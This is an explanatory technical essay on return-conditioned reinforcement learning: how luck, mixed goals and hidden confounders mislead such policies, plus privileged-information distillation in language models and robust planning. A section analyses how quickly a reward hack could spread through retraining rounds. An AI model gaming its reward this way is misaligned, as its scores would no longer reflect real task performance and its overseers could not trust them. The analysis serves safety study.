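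Pei and colleagues justify the check by assuming that the value estimates are exactly right for the best possible policy. Even under this assumption, the system can miss the requested return when chance affects the result. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0, so its expected value is 10. A user requests 10, and the system takes this action. In the better state, the target is still 10, so the system picks an action worth 10 if one is available. In the worse state, it gets 0. The average return is then 5, half the request. Dichotomy of Control avoids this problem by keeping z fixed for the whole episode and forecasting what the policy will actually do.

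Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor in a simulated clinic, where diseases and treatments have random effects. With a moderate target, it earned a 22% higher return than plain imitation and caused 52% fewer adverse events. With an aggressive target, its return was 65% higher and it caused 40% fewer adverse events. Clinicians could adjust the target to trade benefit against risk, but they did not report how closely the clinic returns matched the targets.

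Measuring that match needs care when chance is involved. The robot and Atari tests average the gap between the target and each episode's return. Suppose a win returns 1, a loss returns 0, and a user asks for a 50% win rate. A policy that delivers this rate still misses the target by 0.5 in every game. It is consistent under Yang and colleagues' definition, however, because that definition compares averages.

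### Requesting a low cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer, a 2023 method for safety-critical tasks, lets the user ask for a low cost as well as a high return, where cost counts events such as collisions. The user can then limit a harm that the reward leaves out, provided that somebody recorded it, but a low recorded cost can also result from luck.

Suppose half the recorded drivers drive fast, earn 10 and crash in 1% of trips. The other half drive carefully, earn 8 and crash in 0.01%. If the user requests a return of 10 and no crashes, the matching records are all fast trips that happened to end safely. The policy therefore always drives fast and crashes in 1% of trips, about twice the average in the records. If the user requests only zero crashes, the share of fast driving falls only from 50% to 49.8%, because nearly every fast trip also ended safely.

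Relabelling with expected costs would separate the two styles, since fast driving would be labelled 0.01 and careful driving 0.0001. But such small numbers are hard to estimate. There is about a 37% chance that 100 fast trips would include no crash, in which case the estimated cost would be zero. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the rare disasters that a safety request is supposed to prevent.

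### Has value learning come back?

Conditioning was attractive partly because it avoided value estimates and their errors, and a repair that needs expected returns seems to give up that benefit. Hu and colleagues tested this on six sets of robot recordings, once with rewards at every step and once with all the reward at the end, which makes value learning harder. Their comparisons included an earlier method that relabels the recordings with CQL's value estimates.

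| Method | Reward at every step | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| CQL | 69.9 | 7.2 |
| Relabelling with CQL's values | 53.6 | 43.0 |
| Q-value regularized transformer | 81.0 | 68.6 |

Relabelling made the Decision Transformer worse in both cases, even where CQL did well. This supports the objection, although the test added no randomness, so there was no luck for relabelling to remove. The earlier method would remove little luck anyway. According to Gao and colleagues, it uses the higher of the recorded return and the estimated value, so a lucky high return keeps its label.

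Gao and colleagues found a smaller loss when they delayed the rewards in four sets of recordings. Their method averaged 81.7, compared with 88.0 for the Decision Transformer and 13.4 for CQL. They reached 81.7 by switching to a label equal to the recorded return minus the estimated average return from that state. This label relies less on value estimates, but it is again affected by luck in the episode.

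ESPER avoids bootstrapping because it averages recorded returns, so one wrong estimate does not spread to earlier states. It can still group episodes badly or have too few episodes in a group. If an action is recorded only once and happens to succeed, its estimated success rate is 100%. Choosing the highest estimate makes such errors worse. If 100 groups of 25 episodes each all have a true success rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will typically be about 75%.

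These errors shrink with more data, unlike the error that luck causes in ordinary return conditioning. In the 2048 experiment, ESPER's returns moved closer to the requested ones as its training data grew.

Defenders also reply that the final policy still imitates recorded actions. If it learns only to predict those actions, a wrong label can make it choose the wrong one. But such a label cannot lead the ideal policy to an unrecorded action, as an overestimated value can with an unrestricted maximizer. Imitation offers less protection when a recorded action is dangerous, because one overestimated value can make a rare, reckless action the policy's usual choice.

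It also applies less to methods that put value estimates into the policy's training loss. On one set of recordings of a walking robot, Hu and colleagues' transformer scored 79.4 without value estimates. It scored 87.6 using them only to choose among the imitator's proposed actions, and 97.7 using them only in the training loss, where they can pull the policy away from recorded actions.

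## Does repeated training on the model's own results remove luck?

Labelling episodes with expected returns requires estimates, which can be wrong. Another way to deal with luck is to let the policy act and train it on the recorded results. If the policy has copied a gamble that won by chance, it will gamble again and lose at the usual rate, and those losses can enter the records. Whether these losses correct the policy depends on which records the developer keeps and how many different outcomes the user requests.

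### The training loop

Upside-down reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Request some outcomes and let the current policy act.
2. Label each new episode with the outcome that actually occurred, whatever the request was.
3. Retrain the policy to predict the actions from these labels.
4. Choose new requests and start again.

Repeated training can improve the policy only if it uses the environment's actual responses and some selection of episodes or requests. If a model invented whole episodes, including the environment's responses, and trained on all of them, its policy would on average stay the same.

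Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best episodes and make slightly more ambitious requests. They note that the finished agent may not reliably produce low returns when asked, because it trains on low-return episodes only at the beginning.

The online decision transformer (2022) applies the loop to the Decision Transformer. It can start from fixed records and continue training as it acts. It samples actions from learned probabilities, and its training includes entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for varying its actions.

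*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses both methods as versions of the same loop. The original Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round of that loop.

### Repeating one request

In the favourable case, there is a single yes-or-no goal, the user always requests success, and the developer trains only on successful episodes. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their current success rates.

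Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. The odds in favour of the better action grow by a factor of 1.8 each round.

| Rounds | Probability of the better action | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 64% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 95% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 89.9% |

The loop also solves the earlier example in which no target return produced the best policy. One round of conditioning on winning made the good and bad actions equally likely, and a second round raises the probability of choosing the good action to 99%. Progress is much slower when actions have similar success rates. If one action succeeds 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%, it takes 148 rounds for the probability of choosing the better one to reach 95%.

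Štrupl and colleagues show that this update is the same as an older method, reward-weighted regression, when training uses only episodes that achieved what the user requested. In reward-weighted regression, a policy imitates its own past actions and gives more weight to those that earned more reward. This method converges to the best possible policy, given unlimited data and a model that fits it exactly. So repetition removes luck here, but it does so by turning conditioning into maximizing the chance of success.

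The loop maximizes the chance of the requested event, which may not be what the user wants. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and an even gamble on 5 or −15, suppose the policy again starts by picking each option half the time, and the developer trains on the top tenth of episodes. A quarter of episodes return 5, so the top tenth consists entirely of winning gambles. After one round the policy always gambles and averages −5. Half of its later gambles lose 15, but the developer discards those episodes, so further rounds never correct the mistake.

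Štrupl and colleagues describe the same danger in any procedure that favours the highest-scoring episodes. It arises when high returns are rare even with the best play, moderate returns are easy to get, and attempts at high returns often end badly. But favouring the best episodes helps if the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The stored records then fill up with successes, every request becomes a request for a return of 1, and the loop turns into reward-weighted regression.

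### The loss of the 1/q bound

Selecting the top tenth of episodes once makes no episode more than 10 times as likely as before, by the 1/q bound. In the loop, the next round starts from the policy that this selection produced, so it can add another factor of 10. After k rounds,

Pₖ(τ) ≤ 10ᵏ · P₀(τ),

where P₀(τ) is the probability of episode τ under the original behaviour policy and Pₖ(τ) is its probability after k rounds.

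If each round of training keeps the top-scoring tenth of episodes, an act that always earns the highest score can become 10 times as common per round. An act that starts out occurring once in a million episodes can therefore occur once in a thousand after three rounds and in every episode after six. Six rounds of keeping the top tenth thus allow as much change as one round of keeping the top millionth. The limit on KL divergence rises from 2.3 nats after one round to 13.8 after six.

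These figures are for cases where chance plays no part after the agent starts acting. When chance does play a part, even one round can exceed its factor, as when the courier's reckless shortcut became 1,000 times as common.

The erosion comes from raising the standard each round. If the user keeps requesting the same fixed score and chance plays no part, every episode after the first round already meets the request, so further rounds change nothing. A developer who wants a rising standard can cap the total factor across all rounds. For example, keeping the top 40% in each of five rounds gives a total factor of about 100, the same as keeping the top 1% once. The cap preserves the guarantee but also limits how much the loop can improve the policy.

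### Mixing several requests

Upside-down reinforcement learning usually trains one policy to meet many requests, and relabelling lets it learn even from episodes that missed their goals. This causes a new problem when chance affects the result.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem in an environment with two states and a single decision. The agent starts in state 0 and can try to stay there or move to state 1. Each action has its intended result with probability α and the opposite result otherwise. The user requests each state half the time.

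Let α be 0.6 and start with the best possible policy, which always tries to stay when asked for state 0 and always tries to move when asked for state 1. It succeeds 60% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, the results are:

| Request | Action | Episodes ending in state 0 | Episodes ending in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | Try to stay | 300 | 200 |
| State 1 | Try to move | 200 | 300 |

Relabelling now ignores the original requests. Of the 500 episodes that ended in state 0, 300 came from trying to stay and 200 from trying to move. The retrained policy, when asked for state 0, therefore tries to stay only 60% of the time. The same happens for state 1. Its success rate is

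0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

barely better than choosing at random.

Another round of training leaves success at 52%, because the new policy still uses each action half the time overall and relabelling produces the same proportions again. A policy that starts out choosing at random also improves from 50% to 52% and then stops. Štrupl and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 10,000 episodes per round. The limited sample caused only slight variation in the results, which more data would remove without correcting the error.

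The general formula explains why the policy gets stuck. Write πₙ for the policy after n rounds, g for the requested goal and π̄ₙ(a | s) for the policy's average behaviour over all the goals that users requested. With one step left, the next policy satisfies

πₙ₊₁(a | s, g) ∝ π̄ₙ(a | s) · P(g | s, a).

With a single goal, each round builds on the preference the policy has already learned for that goal, but with several goals, the averaging erases such preferences. The only remaining difference between goals is P(g | s, a), the probability that the action reaches the goal. If chance plays no part, this probability is 1 for actions that reach the goal and 0 for all others, which is enough to recover the right choice. The more the result depends on chance, the more similar these probabilities become, and the less they help distinguish between actions.

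Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2022 that the loop can't converge to the best policy if two goals require different actions in some state with one step left, and every action there has some chance of reaching either goal. The policy could choose correctly for the first goal nearly every time only if the average behaviour consisted almost entirely of actions suited to that goal. The second goal would require the average behaviour to consist almost entirely of different actions, so the policy can't meet both requirements. The proof covers only this last step, but they note that mixing data for different deadlines could cause further errors.

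The two-state example shows that the loop's success rate at reaching goals can fall, even though other researchers had shown that a simplified version of the loop improves a lower bound on that rate. Their finding had suggested that the loop might always converge to the best policy. A policy that no longer changes may still be far from the best one, so the lack of change is not a reliable sign that training should stop.

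One remedy is to keep only the episodes in which the agent reached the requested goal. In the two-state example, this multiplies the odds of the right action by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each round. Starting from equal odds, the policy chooses correctly 98% of the time after ten rounds. But this discards 40% to 50% of the episodes, and many more when goals are hard to reach, so the loop learns more slowly. It also becomes reward-weighted regression again.

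### Environments with little chance

Many practical tasks, such as controlling a robot, involve only a little randomness, and repeated training on the model's own results has often worked well on them. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) try to explain why.

They first prove that if chance plays no part, the policy is optimal after a single round for every request it can both receive and fulfil. The proof assumes unlimited data, exact training and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. They then show that the policy remains nearly optimal when the environment is close enough to a deterministic one. To measure closeness, they add up the differences between the two environments' probabilities for each result of an action, and call the largest such total for any action δ. If every action has its intended result 99% of the time, for example, the probability of the intended result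 differs by 0.01 and those of the alternatives differ by 0.01 in total, so δ is 0.02.

This theorem applies to any fixed number of rounds, but gives no threshold for how small δ must be. For unlimited rounds, nobody has proved that the policy converges in general. Štrupl and colleagues instead find limits on where it can end up if either episodes can begin in every relevant combination of situation and request, or each such combination has only one best action.

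The two-state example meets both conditions. Under the first, if the policy chooses the right action with probability x in one round, it does so in the next with probability at least

x / (x + γ), where γ = (δ/2) / ((1 − δ) · ½).

Here the wrong action reaches the goal at most δ/2 of the time, the right action reaches it at least 1 − δ of the time, and ½ of the episodes request this goal. Repeating the calculation brings the lower limit to 1 − γ. The exact results are known in this example, so we can compare them with the estimate to see how cautious it is.

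| Reliability of actions (α) | Guaranteed probability of right action | Actual probability | Success rate after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 98.0% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 90% | 82.0% |
| 0.75 | none | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.60 | none | 60% | 52.0% |

The best possible success rate equals α, so the loop loses 1 percentage point at a reliability of 0.99 and 12.5 points at 0.75.

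The estimates become much weaker for longer tasks. In a simple grid world, where an agent moves between squares, the guarantee deteriorates quickly once δ exceeds about 0.00001, which corresponds to one unintended result in 200,000 moves. The policies did better than the guarantee in the simulations, and Štrupl and colleagues attribute the gap to their rough estimate of how often the policy visits each situation. For now, the theory supports using the loop in nearly deterministic environments but doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular robot's environment is close enough to deterministic.

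Their simulations also show that more rounds can do harm. In a random walk among three positions, repetition improved the policy when chance played a small part but made it worse when chance played a large part. At δ = 0.25, where actions have an unintended result up to an eighth of the time, success rose sharply in the early rounds and then slowly declined. Across the tests, the best results came at roughly the first to third round. A developer who can measure real performance should therefore do so after every round and keep the best policy rather than the latest one.

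Repeated training can also be unstable. Štrupl and colleagues give an example of an environment where some results are uncertain and others are impossible. From the second round on, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities causes a large jump in the success rate. A policy trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator could therefore perform very differently from one trained in the real environment.

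Such jumps don't happen everywhere. If every result has some chance of occurring, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds changes continuously with the probabilities, though it can still be poor, as in the two-state example. When the environment is nearly deterministic, the policy's choices may jump while its success rate barely changes, because the jumps are only between equally good actions.

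### Adding random actions

Regularization makes the loop easier to analyse. Štrupl and colleagues study a simple version that resembles the entropy bonus in the online decision transformer. After each round, they mix the new policy with a small share ε of completely random choices:

regularized policy = (1 − ε) · new policy + ε / (number of actions).

Every action then keeps some probability, so the policy continues to visit every situation it can reach. This lets them prove stability near deterministic environments without either of the special conditions. They also applied a regularized online decision transformer to a grid world with several equally good routes. The earlier estimate could not cover this case because it applies only when there is a single best action.

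The random choices make the best policy unreachable. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, only one of which is right, the policy chooses correctly at most 92.5% of the time, so it completes a task requiring ten correct choices in a row at most 46% of the time. A smaller ε reduces this loss, but the guarantee then covers only environments that are even closer to deterministic. The estimate includes the factor (ε / number of actions)ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For ten steps with these settings, the factor is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the guarantee has almost no practical use.

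Random choices also weaken the safety case for conditioning, which relies on the policy staying with recorded actions. With these settings, the regularized policy takes each available action at least 2.5% of the time, including dangerous ones that nobody has recorded. The mixing also doesn't fix the problem with several requests, because the relabelled data still combine episodes that the agent collected for different goals.

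### How quickly a reward hack could spread

Marks, who argued for the safety of conditioning, disagreed with a commenter on his essay about how an agent in this loop would discover new behaviour. Marks expected most discoveries to come from small errors in its imitation of people, such as misjudging an angle in a video game, so its experiments would resemble those of a person with slightly mistaken beliefs. The commenter objected that people explore by testing specific ideas, while an imitator's errors are more like the slips of a trembling hand.

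They disagreed more sharply about what would happen after the agent happened to find a reward hack with a very high return. Marks imagined an online decision transformer that stores its last 10,000 episodes and is conditioned on a return in the top 5% of them. If one episode contains a hack, it is one of the 500 episodes in that top 5%. A policy that always hacked would predict the other 499 very badly, so Marks concluded that training should make the hack only slightly more likely and that it would not spread rapidly.

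The commenter thought that a single example could change the agent's behaviour at once. Suppose ordinary returns average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the hack returns 10,000. The model might infer that its earlier estimate of the possible returns was completely wrong and that the true top 5% lies much closer to 10,000, and it would then aim for the hack. Marks replied that the model only imitates stored episodes and doesn't have to estimate where the top 5% begins, because the algorithm calculates this from those episodes.

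Marks is right about an exact model, but the hack can still spread quickly. Suppose the agent can repeat the hack at will, and the developer retrains it after every 10,000 new episodes, using them to replace all the old ones.

| Stored hacks out of 10,000 episodes | Share of the top 500 | Hacks in the next 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 | 4% | 400 |
| 400 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

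The hack becomes 20 times as common each round, the maximum rate under the 1/q bound, until it fills the top 5%. More frequent training speeds this up. If the model retrains after every episode, the expected number of stored hacks grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 500 episodes, so by this estimate hacks fill the top 5% after about 3,100 episodes. Keeping the original human records would not prevent this, because 500 hacks are enough to fill the top 5% of 10,000 episodes.

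The rule for setting requests also matters. Srivastava and colleagues request returns between the best episodes' average and one standard deviation above it. With the commenter's figures and a best set of 500 episodes, a single hack would move this range from about 131–137 to about 151–592. Few if any ordinary episodes score that high, so most requests would fall between normal behaviour and the hack. The records don't determine what a network should do there, and it might well move toward the hack, as the commenter feared. A fixed request for returns between 120 and 130 would avoid this, because a hack that returns 10,000 doesn't match it.

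## Does the model mistake its own actions for inside knowledge?

A policy can misjudge a gamble even when none of the recorded wins came from luck, if the person who produced the records knew something the records leave out. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and who buys or sells accordingly and profits on every recorded trade. A model that learns from these trades without the trader's information buys or sells at random, but still predicts a profit every time. The missing information is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded fact that influenced both the actions and their results.

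### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

In 1,000 records, the expert opens each box about 500 times and finds the prize every time. A model that fits these records exactly will open each box half the time, which is as good as any policy can do without the expert's knowledge. But because the expert always found the prize, the model predicts the prize with certainty once it has opened either box, even though it finds a frog half the time.

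The expert knew where the prize was and chose accordingly, so its choice is evidence of the prize's location, but the model's choice is drawn at random and provides no such evidence. Luck causes a separate error, which averaging over wins and losses can correct. Averaging doesn't correct this one, because the data contain only wins by an expert who knew the location.

### Conditioning and intervening

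The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(prize | box 1) is the chance of a prize among the cases in which somebody was seen to open box 1. P(prize | do(box 1)) is the chance of a prize if something outside the system sets the action to box 1, whatever the usual reasons for choosing it. With θ for the box that holds the prize, the two predictions are

P(prize | box 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

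P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

| | Conditioning on box 1 | Intervening to open box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that box 1 holds the prize | 100% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 100% | 50% |
| Correct when the box is opened by | the expert | the model |

The records alone do not determine which prediction is right. If both boxes always held a prize and the expert chose by tossing a coin, the records would look the same, and the prediction of certain success would be right. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the broader point that with a hidden confounder, the recorded variables generally do not determine an action's effect without further assumptions or information.

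The records can still set limits on the chance that box 1 pays. In half of them, the expert opened box 1 and found a prize. In the other half, nobody looked inside it, so the chance is between 50% and 100%. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach, which is called partial identification.

### A loss that strengthens the wrong belief

The false prediction comes too late to change a single choice, but over several steps it affects later actions. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

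Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is the best one, so conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6. A loss is three times as likely on a poor arm as on the best one, so conditioning on the loss divides those odds by 3, leaving them doubled. The model's probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 20% to 33%, even though the pull won nothing. If the model instead treats its pull as an intervention, rather than as evidence about which arm is best, the factor of 6 disappears and the probability falls to about 8%.

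Ortega and colleagues show three runs with conditioning and three with intervening. Two of the conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these the model pulled the same poor arm in 19 of 20 rounds. All three intervening runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs of each kind are very few, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

### Asking for the prize

Requesting a high return makes the error worse, because the records with the highest returns tend to come from the players who knew most. Suppose the prize gives a return of 10, the frog gives −10, and walking away gives 1. Of 1,000 recorded players, 200 know where the prize is and open the right box. Of the other 800, 760 walk away and 40 open a box at random, and 20 of those 40 find the prize.

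| | Share who knew | Policy opens a box | Policy's average return | Policy finds a frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 20% | 24% | 0.76 | 12% |
| Records that returned 10 | 91% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

A policy conditioned on a return of 10 acts as if it had information about the hidden fact, but it has none. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to how the model treats the requested goal. Choosing a goal is an action, and a model that treats the goal as an observation draws false conclusions about the hidden fact. *Causality of GCRL* describes the same problem as selection bias. The return depends on both the action and the hidden fact, so selecting records by return creates an association between the action and the fact. In a later version of that work, *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, Malenica and Murphy (2023) found that goal-conditioned methods can learn poor policies from such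 data. They were particularly concerned about health care, where unrecorded influences on treatment are common.

Labelling episodes with expected returns does not help here. The records contain 240 opened boxes, of which 220 held the prize, so opening a box gets a label of about 8.3. A policy without information about where the prize is would actually average 0 from opening a box. A value-based learner trained on the same records makes the same mistake. Yang and colleagues' consistency proof also fails here, because opened boxes paid 92% of the time in the records and pay 50% of the time now. Reward maximization avoids the mistake if the learner can open boxes during training and find frogs in some of them.

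### What the remedies need

Ortega and colleagues correct this by updating the model's beliefs on the results of its actions but never on the actions themselves. At each step, the model draws a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and revises its beliefs using only what happens next. This method is Thompson sampling, a well-known way to explore. It requires a causal model that lists the possible hidden facts and how the expert acts under each.

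They also propose training a network to make the corrected predictions directly. For observations, the network predicts what will happen and learns from what does happen, which they call factual teaching. For actions, they use counterfactual teaching. The network predicts the expert's choice and then makes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the right choice, and training penalizes the network by −log P(expert's choice). Play continues from the network's action, even if the expert chose differently. Because the network's own choices are often wrong, it learns not to treat them as evidence about the hidden fact.

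Counterfactual teaching needs an informed expert throughout training, in situations that the network created. Fixed records can't replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the network opens box 2, the record doesn't include what would happen next, and another record that begins with box 2 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from fixed records alone an open problem.

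Recording the hidden fact makes the two predictions agree if the policy can also see the fact when it acts. According to the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, this is impractical for most human behaviour, because so much of what people know is implicit. And if the designers forget to record something, nothing signals the omission, and the model in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it.

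An imperfect measurement of a hidden factor may be enough for a policy to adapt to it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three simulated tasks in which the right medical dose, price or advertising bid depends on a hidden number. A policy that ignores the number learns only the average recorded action, while one that receives a noisy reading of it can adapt. The readings in these tests were right on average, but real measurements may not be.

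Douglas and colleagues tested retraining the model on its own results, a remedy that needs no expert. Their padlock has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten never change, while those of the last five change from game to game. The recorded experts always know the full code, so a small transformer trained on their games learns that whenever somebody flips one of the last five switches, it ends up in the right position. After the model trained on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the KL divergence between its predictions that the lock would open and the true odds fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert games still helped, since a model trained without them succeeded 0.05% of the time.

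Keeping the expert's old records in the training data can weaken the correction. If the model plays the two-box game 1,000 times and adds the results to the expert's 1,000 records, choosing box 1 will have won about 750 times in 1,000, so the model will predict a 75% chance of winning. Training only on its own games gives the correct 50%.

In the version with the option to walk away, a developer who keeps requesting 10 after retraining still selects only the lucky wins. But expected-return labels now work if the developer computes them from the model's own games. Opening a box averages 0 and walking away gives 1, so the policy walks away when the developer requests 1.

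### Experts who never had to look

Correct beliefs are not always enough, because demonstrators who already know a fact don't show how to find it out. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a navigation example in which a teacher program sees every neighbouring square but its student sees only the three squares in front. The student needs to turn around and look, but it can't learn this by imitation because the teacher never does it.

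They show that a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student sees. Their method trains the teacher on a shared representation that keeps only the information both can obtain. They also stop the reward from reshaping this representation, because that would let the teacher's private information back in. In several simulated tasks, the students did better than strong competing methods. The method can't be used with existing records of people because it requires retraining the teacher.

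Developers of language models create the same problem when they show a teacher model the answer and train a student model on what the teacher writes. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), a teacher received 18,388 patient descriptions with the confirmed diagnoses and wrote out reasoning for each. The reasoning often included a phrase of the form "ground truth is X". A smaller student model learned from this reasoning and then had to diagnose 2,000 new cases from the descriptions alone.

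It wrote the phrase in 33.9% of these cases, although nobody had given it the correct answer. The disease it named was wrong 89.1% of the time, and it copied 74.5% of those wrong names into its final answer. Deleting the phrase from the training data raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The gain was small, perhaps because the rest of the reasoning still came from a teacher that had been given the answer. Telling the teacher not to reveal this doesn't solve the problem either. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that instructing a model never to mention its secret hints was unsuccessful.

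The damage can be much greater when every transcript is correct and none looks suspicious. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a model on 800 correct math solutions it had written unaided, and separately on 800 it had written with a solution in view. In a comparison on 100 problems, unaided answers each contained about 183 words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", while answers written with the full solution in view contained about 9.

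| Training data | AIME 2024 contest | MATH500 test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers, written unaided | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers, written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The aided answers were also about one-sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of less doubt from the effect of shorter answers. Either way, conditioning on success would not have helped, because both sets contained only successes.

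A newer technique comes close to counterfactual teaching. The student writes its own attempt, and a copy of the student that can see the solution scores every word. When Kim and colleagues applied this to the same model, its contest score fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Because the copy can see the solution, it doesn't need to hesitate, and its scores train the student not to hesitate either. The technique had worked well in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it does harm when the test problems are more varied than the training problems.

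The student's performance also depends on what its teacher sees. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a student scored 63.0 when its teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints about the steps.

Asking chatbots for good answers may have a similar effect. The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that training a chatbot to give good answers amounts to conditioning on an expert author. Experts rarely invent facts, so the model relies on whatever it has just made up and seldom corrects itself. The essay offers no experiment to support this argument. One commenter pointed to a published transcript in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, starts to state a fact, breaks off because it hasn't worked it out, and goes back to do so.

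### When the problem disappears

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its result. An ordinary model can then learn the effects of actions from records, given enough data on the relevant situations. There is no such influence when the recorded actor was a program whose inputs the developers saved in full, but this is rarely true when the actor was a person.

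The problem also shrinks if the situation or its history reveals the hidden fact. Suppose a mark on the boxes, visible to the model, points to the prize 99% of the time. The model follows the mark 99% of the time, predicts success every time and succeeds 98% of the time, so its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 2. Robert and Qader cite a driving system that relied on this. One program learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene as its input. A second program, with only a camera, imitated it successfully because the images showed the layout information the first had used.

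A long history helps only if the model interprets it correctly. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) points out that an imitator without memory keeps acting at random wherever the expert relied on information the imitator can't see. An imitator with memory can infer that information from the results it has seen, but it can also mistake its own past actions for evidence about it.

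## What does a worst-case guarantee require?

Records that leave out an important fact can still limit an action's chance of success to a range, as with the box that holds the prize somewhere between 50% and 100% of the time. The chance may also be known only as a range because there are too few records or because nobody knows how an opponent will play. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable chances in that range.

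### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard theory comes from operations research, the study of planning problems such as stock control. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started from the fact that people usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and that small errors in them can ruin a policy. A robust Markov decision process therefore replaces the single rule P(s′ | s, a) with a set 𝒫 of possible rules. It scores each policy by the lowest expected return that any rule in the set gives it, and the best robust policy achieves

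max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ].

Suppose a gamble pays 10 or −10 and the alternative always pays 1. The best estimate of the chance of winning is 0.6, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Way of choosing | Gamble | Sure reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return at the estimated chance | 2 | 1 | Gamble |
| Worst case in the range | −2 | 1 | Sure reward |
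| Best case in the range | 6 | 1 | Gamble |
| Request a return of 10 | sometimes returns 10 | never returns 10 | Gamble |

The worst-case figure of −2 is still an average over wins and losses, so a robust policy protects against errors in the assumed odds but not against bad luck. If the chance of winning were known to be exactly 0.6, the set would contain a single rule, and the robust policy would gamble. In 40% of tries, it would lose 10.

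### Working backward from the end

For tasks with several steps, Iyengar proves a robust version of the Bellman equation, the usual rule for planning backward from the end of an episode:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)) ].

V(s) is the return-to-go that the policy can guarantee from state s, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible odds for the next state after action a. At each step, an imaginary adversary picks the worst odds for every action, and the policy then takes the action with the highest value under those odds.

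This works only if the adversary's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Iyengar calls this condition rectangularity, because the set then contains every combination of local choices, just as a rectangle contains every pairing of a horizontal and a vertical position. Under this condition, the adversary's problem splits into many small ones, which a computer can solve one at a time.

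Iyengar also gives an example where assuming the condition gives the wrong answer. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three. But a rectangular adversary can assume a different urn at each stage. It can make all 60 others green for the first announcement, so that the ball is "not green" only a third of the time. It can then make all 60 blue for the second, so that a ball that isn't green is red only a third of the time. The calculated chance of red falls to one in nine, which no such urn could produce.

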